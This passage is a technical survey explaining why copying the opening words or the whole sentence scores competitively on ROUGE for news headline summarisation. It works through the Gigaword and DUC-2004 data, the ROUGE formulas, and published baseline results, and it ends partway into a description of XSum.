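# Why copying the opening words or the whole text scores well on ROUGE in news headline and sentence summarisation

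## Headline summarisation, its test sets and how ROUGE scores a summary

ROUGE is a family of measures that score a summary by the words it shares with a reference, which is a summary or headline that a person wrote for the same text. Copying scores well on news text. In *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015) found that the first 75 characters of an article scored within three points out of 100 of the system that had won a public contest on the same articles. In *Unsupervised Sentence Compression using Denoising Auto-Encoders*, Fevry and Phang (2018) found that copying a whole sentence scored slightly higher than the neural network they had built to shorten it. Neither kind of copying involves any summarising, so copying must do well because of the data, the measure, or how little the systems had learned.

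### From a news sentence to a headline

Most of the experiments on this question concern headline generation, in which a program receives the first sentence of a news story, about 30 words long, and returns a headline of about eight words. In one example from Rush and colleagues, a 17-word sentence reports that the Russian defence minister, Ivanov, has called for the creation of a joint front for combating global terrorism. Their system returns "russia calls for joint front against terrorism". It drops some words ("the creation of"), replaces a phrase with a shorter one ("for combating" becomes "against") and generalises from the minister to the country.

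The input is a sequence of M words and the summary is a sequence of N words, with N smaller than M. An extractive system may use only words from the input. A compression system is a stricter kind of extractive system that may only delete words, so the remaining words keep their order. An abstractive system may use any word in its vocabulary. Rush and colleagues warn that the literature does not apply these labels consistently, and that some systems that their designers call abstractive would be extractive under these definitions. Copying the opening eight words is a crude form of compression that deletes everything after the eighth word. Copying the whole sentence does not meet the definition of a summary, because N then equals M.

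### The two test sets

The older test set, DUC-2004, comes from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began in 2001. According to NIST's *DUC 2004*, its staff chose 50 news events and about ten articles on each, 500 articles in all, from the Associated Press and New York Times newswires. NIST's assessors summarised every article in at most 75 bytes, which is 75 characters of plain English text, including spaces. Eight people each summarised half of the articles, so every article has four references. The assessors could write a list of key words instead of sentences.

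NIST set the same 75-byte limit for the competing systems. It cut longer outputs to fit before scoring and gave no bonus for shorter ones, reasoning that an application has a fixed space for a summary and that leaving part of it empty is a waste. NIST scored this task only with ROUGE.

Rush and colleagues gave their system only the first sentence of each article, and later work did the same. NIST's assessors had the complete article when they wrote the reference summaries, so some references contain facts that are missing from the system's input.

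DUC-2004 is far too small to train a neural network, so Rush and colleagues built a headline set from Gigaword, an archive of about 9.5 million articles from several news agencies. They paired the first sentence of each article with its headline and treated the headline as the reference summary. Many pairs made no sense, so they removed training pairs in which the headline shared no words with the sentence except stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), or contained a byline, other editing marks, a question mark or a colon. They also put all text in lower case, replaced every digit with a # sign and replaced the rarest words with a placeholder. The public version has 3,803,957 pairs for training, 189,651 for validation and 1,951 for testing, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Gigaword*.

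The first filter guarantees that every training headline shares at least one content word with its sentence, which tilts the data a little towards copying. The headlines are not strictly summaries of the first sentence, because an editor wrote each one for the whole article, and Fevry and Phang point out that some contain information the sentence lacks. The evaluation data is noisier still. Rush and colleagues print sample outputs alongside a reference headline that ends in "by julie bradford", and those three words lower every system's score.

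NLP-progress' *Summarization*, a public record of results in the field, gives average lengths for both sets, in tokens (words and punctuation marks).

| | DUC-2004 | Gigaword headline set |
|---|---|---|
| Use | testing only | training and testing |
| Test items | 500 articles | 1,951 sentence–headline pairs |
| Average input | 35.6 tokens | 31.4 tokens |
| References per item | 4 | 1 |
| Average reference | 10.4 tokens | 8.3 tokens |

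Counts vary somewhat with the counting method. *References Matter* (2025), a study of how the choice of reference affects scores, reports that the DUC-2004 references average 11.9 tokens and 70 characters over 489 of the articles. By either count, NIST's assessors used nearly all the space they were allowed.

The test samples also vary between papers. Rush and colleagues tested on 2,000 Gigaword pairs, Fevry and Phang drew their own 10,000 from the validation portion, and one later group removed 54 noisy pairs from the public test set before scoring. A difference of a point or so between two papers may come only from the choice of samples, so it is safer to compare scores within a single paper.

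Both test sets are still in use. *A Decoding Algorithm for Length-Control Summarization Based on Directed Acyclic Transformers* (2025) trains on Gigaword, tests on both sets, and uses ROUGE as its main measure. It also uses a large language model in place of human raters to choose between pairs of summaries.

### What ROUGE counts

Chin-Yew Lin, of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, described ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in a 2004 paper, *ROUGE: A Package for Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*. It is still the default measure for summaries. *References Matter* surveyed recent summarisation papers from three language-technology conferences and found that 79 per cent used ROUGE.

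ROUGE-1 counts single words that the summary and the reference share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, gaps allowed. (NIST and Rush and colleagues write "longest common substring", a term that normally rules out gaps. The measure allows them.) Each of the three yields a recall, the share of the reference that the summary matches, and a precision, the share of the summary that matches the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower one:

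F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Let c be the number of words in the summary and r the number in the reference. A text of c words has c − 1 adjacent pairs. Let m be the number of matched words, m₂ the number of matched pairs and ℓ the length of the longest common subsequence. A word that occurs twice in the summary but once in the reference counts as one match. The formulas below give recall, precision and F1 in the same way as *Automatic Generation of Highlights for Academic Paper Via Prompt-based Learning* (2026).

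| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | m / r | m / c | 2m / (c + r) |
| ROUGE-2 | m₂ / (r − 1) | m₂ / (c − 1) | 2m₂ / (c + r − 2) |
| ROUGE-L | ℓ / r | ℓ / c | 2ℓ / (c + r) |

The short form of F1 in the last column takes two lines of algebra. For single words, precision times recall is m²/(cr), and precision plus recall is m/c + m/r, or m(c + r)/(cr). Divide twice the first by the second, and the cr and one m cancel:

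F1 = (2m² / cr) ÷ (m(c + r) / cr) = 2m / (c + r)

F1 is the fraction of all the words in the two texts, c + r, that have a match in the other text. Each match accounts for two of those words, one in each text. The denominator includes the summary's length, so changing that length can change the score even when the matches stay the same.

### A worked example

*Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (Schumann, Mou and colleagues, 2020) quotes a sentence from the Gigaword test set that begins "a german registered container ship ran aground at". The rest of the sentence gives the location as the entrance to the port of Le Havre and reports no casualties. The reference headline is "container ship runs aground in french port".

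Suppose the summary is those first eight words, so c = 8 and r = 7. Three words, "container", "ship" and "aground", match. Recall is 3/7, or 0.43, and precision is 3/8, or 0.38. F1 is 2 × 3 / (8 + 7) = 6/15 = 0.40.

For ROUGE-2, the summary has seven pairs of adjacent words and the reference has six. Only "container ship" appears in both. Recall is 1/6, precision is 1/7, and F1 is 2/13, about 0.15.

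For ROUGE-L, the longest common subsequence is "container … ship … aground", with a gap where the two texts have different verbs. It is three words long, so ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1, at 0.40. The two scores are always equal when the matched words appear in the same order in both texts, and ROUGE-L is never higher than ROUGE-1.

The copied text loses points on the verb, because "ran" doesn't match "runs" even though "ran aground" and "runs aground" describe the same event. Over and Yen record in *An Introduction to DUC-2004* that NIST switched on stemming for the contest, which strips word endings so that "ships" can match "ship". Stemming would not help here, because it reduces "runs" to "run" but leaves "ran" unchanged. If the reporter had written "runs", ROUGE-1 would rise from 0.40 to 0.53 (8/15). ROUGE-2 would triple, from 2/13 to 6/13, because one changed word breaks two word pairs. News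 reports use the past tense and headlines the present, so a copied verb will often fail to match.

ROUGE can give a bad summary a high score and a good one a low score. The reference with its words in reverse order would get a perfect ROUGE-1, because ROUGE-1 ignores word order, though its ROUGE-2 would be zero and its ROUGE-L 1/7. "Vessel stranded outside le havre" would be a fair headline for the story but would score zero on all three measures. NLP-progress also warns that a summary can express the content of the reference without sharing its words.

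### From one sentence to a benchmark score

Researchers average these numbers over all the items in a test set and usually multiply by 100, so that 0.40 becomes 40. Which of the three they report depends on the test set. On DUC-2004 they usually report recall, after cutting each summary at 75 bytes. Recall doesn't penalise length, so without the cut a system could raise its score by returning more text. Rush and colleagues also used recall on Gigaword, but researchers soon switched to F1 there and dropped the cut. This changes a system's score. The best version of Rush and colleagues' system has a ROUGE-1 of 31.00 in their own paper, but NLP-progress lists it at 29.76 in F1.

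Where an item has several references, ROUGE software scores the summary against each one and takes either the best score or the mean. More references allow for more acceptable wordings and make the results more stable. *References Matter* tested this stability by picking references at random, ranking a group of systems by their scores, and repeating the process 100 times. With a single reference per item, the ROUGE rankings from different draws agreed only weakly to moderately, so another equally good reference could have changed the order of the systems. The study did not include Gigaword, but Gigaword has only one headline per sentence, so the same problem could arise there.

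Even human summaries score far below 100. The same study scored each human summary in DUC-2004 against the other human summaries of that article, and the average ROUGE-L was 24.88. People who condense the same article into 75 characters choose different words, and often different facts. The container-ship score of 40 is therefore high, and nearly twice the average score of the first eight words over the whole Gigaword test set.

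### What the baselines are

A baseline is a simple method with obvious limitations. A more complex system has to beat the baseline's score before its designers can credit the added complexity, which is why NIST scored baselines alongside the contest entries. A good baseline isolates one easy way of scoring well. For example, Rush and colleagues included a program that finds the training sentence most like the input and returns that sentence's headline, to test how well a system could score by remembering old headlines.

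The lead baselines do the same job for copying the start of the input:

- The prefix baseline copies the first 75 characters. NIST's *Operational definitions of the DUC 2004 baseline summaries* gives it in one line: "Take the first 75 bytes of the TEXT of the document". The cut pays no attention to word boundaries. In the container-ship sentence it falls one letter before the end of "french", and the leftover "frenc" matches nothing.
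- The first-n-words baseline usually takes n = 8 on the Gigaword headline set, since headlines there average about eight words.
- The percentage baseline copies a fixed share of the input. Schumann and colleagues added it because several systems aimed for half the length of the input, roughly 15 words, and a comparison with an eight-word copy would have favoured them.
- Lead-3 copies the first three sentences of an article. It belongs to a different task, in which a program summarises a whole article in several sentences. The usual data for that is the CNN/Daily Mail set, with articles of 781 tokens and summaries of 56 on average.

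The full-text baseline returns the input unshortened. Fevry and Phang report it next to their own results, and its output averages 31.3 words, almost four times the length of a headline. It shows what a system can score without leaving anything out.

These methods all copy professional prose, which gives them an advantage that most simple methods lack. In another task of the 2004 contest, which asked for longer summaries, NIST's assessors graded the quality of the language as well as the content, and the baseline was again the opening of a news story. Over and Yen noted that the opening was not really a baseline for language quality, because "it is contiguous human-authored text".

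## What copying the opening words or the whole input scores

Rush and colleagues scored the prefix baseline alongside seven systems on DUC-2004, and alongside five of those seven on 2,000 pairs they held out from Gigaword.

Four of the systems are older or simpler methods. TOPIARY, the winner of the 2004 contest, shortens a sentence using grammatical rules and then appends key phrases from the full article. COMPRESS, published by Clarke and Lapata in 2008, deletes words within grammatical limits and uses a language model (a program that estimates how likely a string of words is) to pick the result that reads most like a headline. A 2010 system by Woodsend and colleagues rewrites a sentence using syntactic rules. The fourth is the retrieval program that reuses old headlines.

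The other three systems learned from the Gigaword training pairs. MOSES+ is a statistical translation program that treats the headline as a translation of the sentence. ABS is Rush and colleagues' neural network, and ABS+ is the same network after a tuning step that favours words from the input.

The scores are ROUGE recall.

| System | ROUGE-1, DUC-2004 | ROUGE-1, Gigaword | ROUGE-2, DUC-2004 | ROUGE-2, Gigaword | ROUGE-L, DUC-2004 | ROUGE-L, Gigaword |
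|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 11.06 | 16.91 | 1.67 | 5.55 | 9.67 | 15.58 |
| COMPRESS | 19.77 | 19.63 | 4.02 | 5.13 | 17.30 | 18.28 |
| Woodsend and colleagues | 22 | – | 6 | – | 17 | – |
| Prefix baseline | 22.43 | 23.14 | 6.49 | 8.25 | 19.65 | 21.73 |
| TOPIARY | 25.12 | – | 6.46 | – | 20.12 | – |
| MOSES+ | 26.50 | 28.77 | 8.13 | 12.10 | 22.85 | 26.44 |
| ABS | 26.55 | 30.88 | 7.06 | 12.22 | 22.05 | 27.77 |
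| ABS+ | 28.18 | 31.00 | 8.49 | 12.65 | 23.81 | 28.34 |

TOPIARY, the best system of 2004, beats the 75-character prefix by 2.69 points on ROUGE-1 but by only 0.47 on ROUGE-L, and they tie on ROUGE-2, where the prefix is ahead by 0.03. The key phrases TOPIARY appends probably explain this. An appended topic word can match a word in a reference and raise ROUGE-1, but it seldom appears next to the same word as in the reference, so it adds little to ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs.

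COMPRESS scores lower than the prefix on both test sets and all three measures, even though it uses the sentence's grammar and a language model of headlines. Its largest relative loss is on ROUGE-2. Each deletion inside a sentence breaks up original pairs of adjacent words and creates a new pair across the gap, while the prefix keeps all its pairs intact, except that its last word may be cut off.

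The trained systems clearly outscore the prefix. ABS+ beats it by 5.75 ROUGE-1 points on DUC-2004 and by 7.86 on Gigaword, where the references are real headlines like those ABS+ was trained on. Rush and colleagues report that ABS+ is significantly better than TOPIARY on every DUC-2004 measure, but they report no such test against the prefix and say only that it does "surprisingly well" on ROUGE-1.

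These results don't include a full-text baseline. On DUC-2004, the 75-byte cut would reduce a copy of the whole sentence to the prefix baseline, and recall without a cut doesn't penalise length, so a full-text baseline is informative only with F1.

### The whole sentence against its first eight words

Fevry and Phang used ROUGE F1 without truncating the outputs, on their own sample of 10,000 Gigaword pairs. They trained their network without headlines. They added words from two other sentences to a news sentence until it was 40 to 60 per cent longer, shuffled the result in two-word blocks, and trained the network to recover the original. At test time they gave it an ordinary sentence and had it produce an output half as long. One version also received a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the meaning of the input.

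For comparison, they trained a standard supervised network on sentence–headline pairs and listed the score Nallapati and colleagues (2016) published for a supervised model.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 28.91 | 10.22 | 25.08 | 31.3 |
| First eight words | 26.90 | 9.65 | 25.19 | 8 |
| Unsupervised network | 27.72 | 7.55 | 23.43 | 15.4 |
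| Unsupervised network with embedding | 28.42 | 7.82 | 24.95 | 15.6 |
| Supervised network | 35.50 | 15.54 | 32.45 | 15.4 |
| Nallapati and colleagues, supervised | 34.97 | 17.17 | 32.70 | – |

On ROUGE-1, copying the whole sentence scores highest and copying the first eight words scores lowest, but these two and the two unsupervised networks are all within about two points of one another. On ROUGE-2, both copies score higher than both networks, with the whole sentence 2.40 points ahead of the better network and the first eight words 1.83 ahead. On ROUGE-L, the first eight words score highest, only 0.11 points ahead of the whole sentence.

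A paper that reported only ROUGE-1, with the eight-word copy as its only baseline, could have presented these networks as a small improvement on copying. Including either the full-text copy or the other two measures removes that improvement. Fevry and Phang reported all of these results. They call simple baselines in summarisation "unusually strong", which they attribute to news terms that headlines rarely reword, and they used human raters because they did not trust ROUGE to judge their outputs.

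The supervised networks score much higher. Fevry and Phang's own supervised network scores 6.59 points higher than copying the whole sentence on ROUGE-1 and 5.32 points higher on ROUGE-2, and its outputs have the same average length as the unsupervised ones.

### The same eight words on another sample

Schumann and colleagues also scored the first eight words of each sentence with F1, but on the standard test set of 1,951 pairs. They got 21.39, while Fevry and Phang got 26.90. Copying eight words involves no training or random choices, so the method cannot explain the 5.5-point difference. The test pairs differ, and the scoring software or its settings may differ too.

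Fevry and Phang had used what Schumann and colleagues call a "private test set", so Schumann's group retrained Fevry and Phang's network with its published code and scored it on the standard pairs. The extra training data they list suggests that they retrained the version with the sentence embedding. If so, the two can be compared directly.

| | Measure | Fevry and Phang's sample | Standard test set | Change |
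|---|---|---|---|---|
| First eight words | ROUGE-1 | 26.90 | 21.39 | −5.51 |
| | ROUGE-2 | 9.65 | 7.42 | −2.23 |
| | ROUGE-L | 25.19 | 20.03 | −5.16 |
| Unsupervised network with embedding | ROUGE-1 | 28.42 | 23.16 | −5.26 |
| | ROUGE-2 | 7.82 | 5.93 | −1.89 |
| | ROUGE-L | 24.95 | 20.11 | −4.84 |

The copy and the network both score lower on the standard set, by nearly the same amount on each measure. The drop is about five points on ROUGE-1 and seems to come from the standard pairs or the way they are scored, so the network's lower score needn't mean that the retraining went badly.

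An error of this size can reverse a conclusion. One of Schumann and colleagues' systems, which picks eight words from the sentence using a language model trained on headlines, scores 26.32. It beats copying the first eight words by 4.93 points on the pairs it was scored on, but looks slightly worse than copying when compared with Fevry and Phang's figure of 26.90.

Rush and colleagues' score of 23.14 for the prefix is not comparable with either figure because it measures recall for a 75-character copy. The pairs are probably almost the same as in the standard set. Chopra, Auli and Rush (2016), in *Abstractive Sentence Summarization with Attentive Recurrent Neural Networks*, reused the 2,000 held-out pairs but removed those with an empty headline, which would explain why the public set has 1,951. No summary can match an empty headline, so if all 49 missing pairs were of this kind and counted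 as zeros, removing them would raise the prefix's score from 23.14 to about 23.7.

Papers still choose their own samples. *Noise Your Prompt* (2026), which trains a diffusion language model on Gigaword, keeps only pairs of at most 80 tokens whose headline has at least three words, which leaves 3,950 validation pairs. So none of the lead scores above could serve as a baseline for it. Its filter would probably raise a lead score, since it discards the shortest headlines.

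Baseline scores vary much less on DUC-2004, because everyone scores the same articles against the same four references with the same length cutoff. Schumann and colleagues report 22.50, 6.49 and 19.72 for the 75-character lead, and Rush and colleagues reported 22.43, 6.49 and 19.65 five years earlier.

### What "competitive" means here

Comparisons on the same pairs give a fairly precise answer, and it depends on the kind of system.

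Copying scores higher than the retrieval program and the COMPRESS system, and about the same as Woodsend and colleagues' system. TOPIARY scores higher than copying only on single words.

Copying scores level with or slightly above the neural systems of 2018 and 2019 that learned without any headlines. The DUC-2004 results collected by Schumann and colleagues include two such systems from 2019. SEQ3, by Baziotis and colleagues, compresses a sentence so that a second network can rebuild it, and scores 22.13 on ROUGE-1. BottleSum, by West and colleagues, searches for a short text that helps to predict the article's next sentence, and scores 22.85. Copying the opening words scores 22.50, and its ROUGE-2 score is higher than that of either system.

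Schumann and colleagues' percentage baseline is a stricter test on the standard Gigaword set, where it copies the first half of the sentence to match the output length of SEQ3 and of Fevry and Phang's network.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the sentence | 24.97 | 8.65 | 22.43 | 14.6 |
| SEQ3 | 24.70 | 7.97 | 22.14 | 15.1 |
| Fevry and Phang's network, retrained | 23.16 | 5.93 | 20.11 | 14.8 |

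Copying is ahead on all three measures. The lead over SEQ3 is small enough to ignore, but neither network could outscore half a sentence.

Systems trained on headlines did better, even when the headlines weren't paired with their source sentences. Schumann and colleagues list two such systems on the same test set. Wang and Lee's network (2018), trained to make its shortened text resemble real headlines, scores 27.29 on ROUGE-1 with outputs averaging 10.8 words. Zhou and Rush's system (2019), which searches for a fluent summary using a language model trained on headlines, scores 26.48 with outputs averaging 9.3 words. Copying the first ten words scores 23.03.

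Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and Ifrim (2022), in *Efficient Unsupervised Sentence Compression by Fine-tuning Transformers with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network without reference headlines to decide which words of a sentence to keep. They rewarded it for fluent output, for staying close to the sentence's meaning and for hitting a target length. It scores 29.14 on the standard set with outputs of 7.7 words on average, against 21.39 for the first eight words. They took the results of other methods from earlier papers, so their score for the first eight words repeats Schumann and colleagues' measurement and does not confirm it. When the network tried only a few candidate outputs at each training step, it tended to settle on extracting the first words of every sentence.

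Supervised systems score well above copying in every study. The margin on ROUGE-1 is 4 to 6 points in Rush and colleagues' DUC-2004 results, 6 to 8 in their Gigaword results, and 6 to 9 in Fevry and Phang's, depending on which copying baseline is used. The margin has since grown. The highest ROUGE-1 that NLP-progress lists for the standard Gigaword set is 39.51, from ProphetNet in 2020, which is 18 points above copying the first eight words. On DUC-2004, the highest listed score is 32.57, about 10 points above the prefix. These last two margins compare figures from different papers, but the test pairs are the same and the gaps are far larger than the differences that scoring software usually causes.

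Up to about 2019, copying was competitive with neural systems trained without headlines and with some older systems. Neural systems trained on headlines, whether or not the headlines were paired with sentences, clearly outscored copying.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a lead or full-text baseline on either headline set. The latest lead result on the standard Gigaword pairs appears to be one that Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues reprinted in 2022. The NLP-progress tables for Gigaword and DUC-2004 include no lead baseline, so they don't show how much of a score could come from copying.

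The omission now does little harm on Gigaword. *A Decoding Algorithm for Length-Control Summarization Based on Directed Acyclic Transformers* reports 36.74 on ROUGE-1, 17.22 on ROUGE-2 and 33.87 on ROUGE-L on the standard pairs, with outputs averaging 8.4 words. Copying the first eight words scores about 15 points lower on ROUGE-1.

On DUC-2004 the same paper's best system scores 30.11. The weakest of its comparison systems, a supervised one called BERT-CRF, scores 23.69, about one point above the prefix. The paper limits outputs there to a fifth of the input, or roughly seven words, while the 75-character prefix holds about thirteen, so the small gap doesn't show that BERT-CRF barely improves on copying. Scoring the first fifth of each sentence would have given a fair comparison with little extra work. *References Matter* scored only four large language models on DUC-2004, so its results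 don't show the gap between a current model and the prefix either.

Lead baselines still score well on longer news summaries. NLP-progress lists Lead-3, which copies the first three sentences, at 40.34 ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail. The figure comes from a 2017 paper by See and colleagues, whose own best system scored 39.53. In Korean, *Naver-News-KO* (2026) gives Lead-3 a ROUGE-1 of 55.1. A language model fine-tuned on the same news data scores 1.5 points higher on ROUGE-1 and 3.7 points higher on ROUGE-2. In Hindi, *Can Classical Semantic-Extractive Summarization Be Evaluated in Hindi?* (2026) rebuilt a published unsupervised system that selects whole sentences and tested it on two news collections. The system scored 18.6 against 22.8 for Lead-3 on one collection, and 25.6 against 52.2 on the other. TextRank, another unsupervised method, also scored below Lead-3. Lead-3 scored more than twice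 as high on one Hindi collection as on the other, a much wider gap than between the two Gigaword samples.

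## Why the opening of a news story shares words with its headline

Reporters put the main facts of a story at the top and leave details and background for later paragraphs, a layout called the inverted pyramid. A headline gives the main facts in fewer words, so its words are most likely to appear at the top of the story.

Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, in *Neural Text Summarization*, measured how closely news articles follow the inverted pyramid. They asked people to mark the most important sentences in a random sample of 100 articles from the CNN/Daily Mail set. Nearly 60 per cent of the important material was in the first third of the article, about 25 per cent in the middle third and about 15 per cent in the last.

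### A data set made of first sentences

Rush and colleagues used only each article's first sentence, the top of the inverted pyramid, as the input in their Gigaword headline set. They did not explain this choice. Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, suggest that the first sentence was already a strong extractive baseline, that Rush and colleagues wanted to see how well a network could rewrite it, and that training on full articles took too long.

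Matsumaru and colleagues found that an average Gigaword article has 477.6 words and its first sentence has 31.3, or 6.6 per cent of the article. Position helps a copying method twice, because the data set uses only the first sentence, which is the most likely to resemble the headline, and the method then copies the first words of that sentence. An eight-word copy is the first 1.7 per cent of the article.

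Matsumaru and colleagues also tested how much of a headline's content the first sentence covers. For 1,000 pairs from the Gigaword test set, three people judged whether a reader could infer the headline from the text. At least two of the three said yes for 70.3 per cent of the headlines when the text was the first sentence, and for 92.8 per cent when it was the full article. The first sentence has one-fifteenth of the article's words but supports about three-quarters as many headlines. One headline it didn't support, "Three foreign boxers join British stable", was paired with a sentence about a promoter signing "three world title contenders", which doesn't mention that they are foreign.

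### Whether the test pairs went through the filter

Rush and colleagues removed training pairs whose headline shared no content word with the sentence. If they had also removed such pairs from the test set, copying would score well partly because those are the pairs on which it scores almost nothing.

Their paper describes the filter as a step for the training set and the test set as a random held-out sample. Four of the eleven Gigaword sample pairs they print have headlines that break the filter's rules. One ends in a byline, and three contain a colon, such as "tennis: davydenko pulls out of sydney with injury". The held-out pairs also included the empty headlines that Chopra and colleagues later removed. Some of the inputs are nearly empty too. Matsumaru and colleagues skipped sentences shorter than ten characters, which left 1,936 test pairs, 15 fewer than the standard set. The filter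 was evidently not applied to the test pairs, so it did not raise the lead baseline's score on them.

The validation pairs probably did go through the filter. The instructions that Rush, Chopra and Weston published with their code use a validation file with "filter" in its name. *Self-organized Hierarchical Softmax* (2017), which trained a headline system on the same data, reports about 400,000 validation pairs, while the public version has 189,651.

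The filter may explain why copying the first eight words scored 26.90 on Fevry and Phang's pairs, which came from the validation portion, but only 21.39 on the standard test set. If about a fifth of the standard test pairs scored zero and the rest resembled the validation pairs, the filter would account for the whole gap, since four-fifths of 26.90 is about 21.5.

### How many words a headline shares with its sentence

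Rush and colleagues found that the headline and sentence in each training pair share an average of 4.6 distinct words, 2.6 of which occur in the sentence's first 75 characters. Headlines average 8.3 words, so the shared words make up about 55 per cent of a headline. In their results table, however, only 45.6 per cent of the words in human headlines also occur in the input, and Schumann and colleagues report 45 per cent.

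The two figures probably differ because they describe different pairs. The 4.6 comes from training pairs that had passed the filter, and the 45.6 per cent appears to come from the unfiltered test pairs. If 18 per cent of the test headlines shared no word with their sentence and the rest resembled the training headlines, the share would fall from 55 per cent to about 45. That 18 per cent is close to the one-fifth that would explain the gap in the eight-word scores. Both calculations are rough, because they divide one average by another and treat the discarded pairs as having no overlap. The figures also use different units, but this does not explain the gap. The 4.6 counts each distinct word once and the 45.6 per cent counts every occurrence, so headlines that repeat a shared word would make the percentage higher, not lower.

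The prefix baseline shows a similar drop. Based on the training pairs, the first 75 characters should match 2.6 of 8.3 headline words on average, a ROUGE-1 recall of about 31, but the prefix scored 23.14 on the test pairs.

### Where in the sentence the headline's words come from

The first 75 characters hold about 13 words, or roughly two-fifths of a 31-word sentence. If the 4.6 words shared with the headline were spread evenly through the sentence, about 1.9 of them would fall there. The actual count is 2.6, about a third higher.

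Schumann and colleagues divided each sentence in the test set into quarters and counted how many of the headline's words came from each. They found the same mild preference for words near the start of the sentence.

This skew probably comes from how reporters build sentences. They tend to put the actor and the event first, and the time and the source of the information last. Six of the eleven sentences that Rush and colleagues print end by naming a source, with phrases such as "officials said saturday" or "the military reported monday". In the container-ship sentence, all five words shared with the headline are in the first half, with three in the first eight words and the other two, "french" and "port", in the next six. The second half gives the day and the lack of casualties, which the headline omits.

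In other sentences, the shared words come late. One of the printed headlines is "time caught up with nz 's gutsy clark says australian fm". Its source sentence opens with the Australian foreign minister congratulating New Zealand's new prime minister-elect, and "clark" and "gutsy" appear only near the end. Only "australian" matches among the first eight words, so copying them gives a ROUGE-1 of 2/19, or 0.11.

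Some unsupervised systems draw more on the start of the sentence than headline writers do. In Schumann and colleagues' analysis, Zhou and Rush's system, which builds its summary from left to right, draws more heavily on the first quarter of the sentence than the headlines do. SEQ3 and Wang and Lee's network draw strongly on the first half. Both include a second network that rebuilds the sentence from the summary, and Schumann and colleagues suspect that the beginning of the sentence is enough for it to do so. Such systems return much the same words as the lead baseline, which helps to explain why their scores are often close to it.

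The mild skew does give the opening words an advantage over words chosen poorly from the full sentence. Schumann and colleagues ran a version of their program that picked ten words only for closeness in meaning to the sentence. It scored 20.31 on ROUGE-1 and 4.08 on ROUGE-2, while copying the first ten words scored 23.03 and 7.95.

### Lead-3 on CNN/Daily Mail

On CNN/Daily Mail the input is the full article, so position helps a lead baseline only once, in the choice of sentences. That was enough in 2017, when See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, introduced the pointer-generator, a neural network that can either copy a word from the article or generate one from its vocabulary at each step. They also added a mechanism to stop it repeating itself. Besides the ROUGE-1 gap of 40.34 to 39.53, Lead-3 was ahead by 17.70 to 17.28 on ROUGE-2 and by 36.57 to 36.38 on ROUGE-L. The last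 gap is within the margin of error of 0.25 points, but the ROUGE-1 gap is well outside it. (Lead-3 scores about a point lower on a version of the data that has codes in place of names.)

One of the two explanations See and colleagues offer is that news articles tend to put the most important information first. Their network scored significantly higher on ROUGE when given only the first 400 tokens of each article than when given the first 800.

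The other is that the reference summaries are hard to predict. An article in this set has about 39 sentences, and a writer can pick three or four highlights from it in many equally good ways. A system that makes a sensible but different choice gets little credit, so the opening is the safest choice. Kryściński and colleagues found little agreement among readers on such choices. They asked people to summarise articles averaging 16.6 sentences and mark the sentences they had used. On average, only 0.63 sentences per article were marked by at least three of the five readers.

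ROUGE counts only exact word matches, which might also favour a copy. See and colleagues checked this with METEOR, which can also give credit for synonyms, paraphrases and words with the same stem. Lead-3 scored 3.16 METEOR points higher than the network with exact matches only, and 3.49 points higher with the other kinds of match included. The network did reword some of its text, but credit for rewording did not narrow the gap, which suggests that the layout of news is the main cause.

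Systems improved slowly after that. Kryściński and colleagues scored 13 systems from 2017 and 2018, and eight beat Lead-3 on ROUGE-1, the best by 1.35 points. When they scored the same outputs against the Lead-3 text instead of the human summary, every system's ROUGE-1 rose, from about 40 to between 52 and 79. The systems' summaries shared far more words with the article's first three sentences than with the kind of human summary they had been trained to write.

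### What happens when a network cannot learn position

A system that picks the opening may have learned where good sentences usually are, or it may have recognised important content that happens to come first. To separate these explanations, Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018), in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, trained a network to select whole sentences from a document, then trained a second version on documents with their sentences in random order. The second version could not learn that useful sentences come early. They tested both versions on documents in the normal order.

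They did this on three news collections and three others: personal stories from Reddit, transcripts of office meetings, and medical journal articles. The scores are ROUGE-2 recall, and every method had the same word limit within a collection.

| Collection | Lead baseline | Network, normal order | Network, shuffled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 24.4 | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| New York Times | 32.3 | 35.7 | 25.6 |
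| DUC 2002 | 21.5 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
| Reddit stories | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| Meetings | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Medical articles | 9.3 | 17.7 | 14.9 |

The network that could not learn position scored below the lead baseline on all three news collections, though only by 0.3 points on DUC 2002. It scored above the baseline on the Reddit stories, meetings and medical articles. Shuffling made no significant difference on the Reddit stories and slightly helped on the meetings. It lowered the score on the medical articles, so position matters there too, but copying the opening gets only about half the network's score. The most useful sentences in a journal article presumably come after its first 200 words.

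Kedzie and colleagues also hid whole classes of words from a similar network. With all nouns hidden, it lost 0.1 points on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.4 on the New York Times articles, but 1.7 of its 5.5 points on the meetings. It chose sentences from news stories nearly as well without the nouns, so it was getting little from the content of those sentences.

### XSum, a news collection on which the lead fails

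Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum, a news dataset designed not to reward copying, from 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each article begins with a sentence that sums up the story, usually written by the article's own author. They removed that sentence and used it as the reference summary, so a system has to produce it from the rest of the text.

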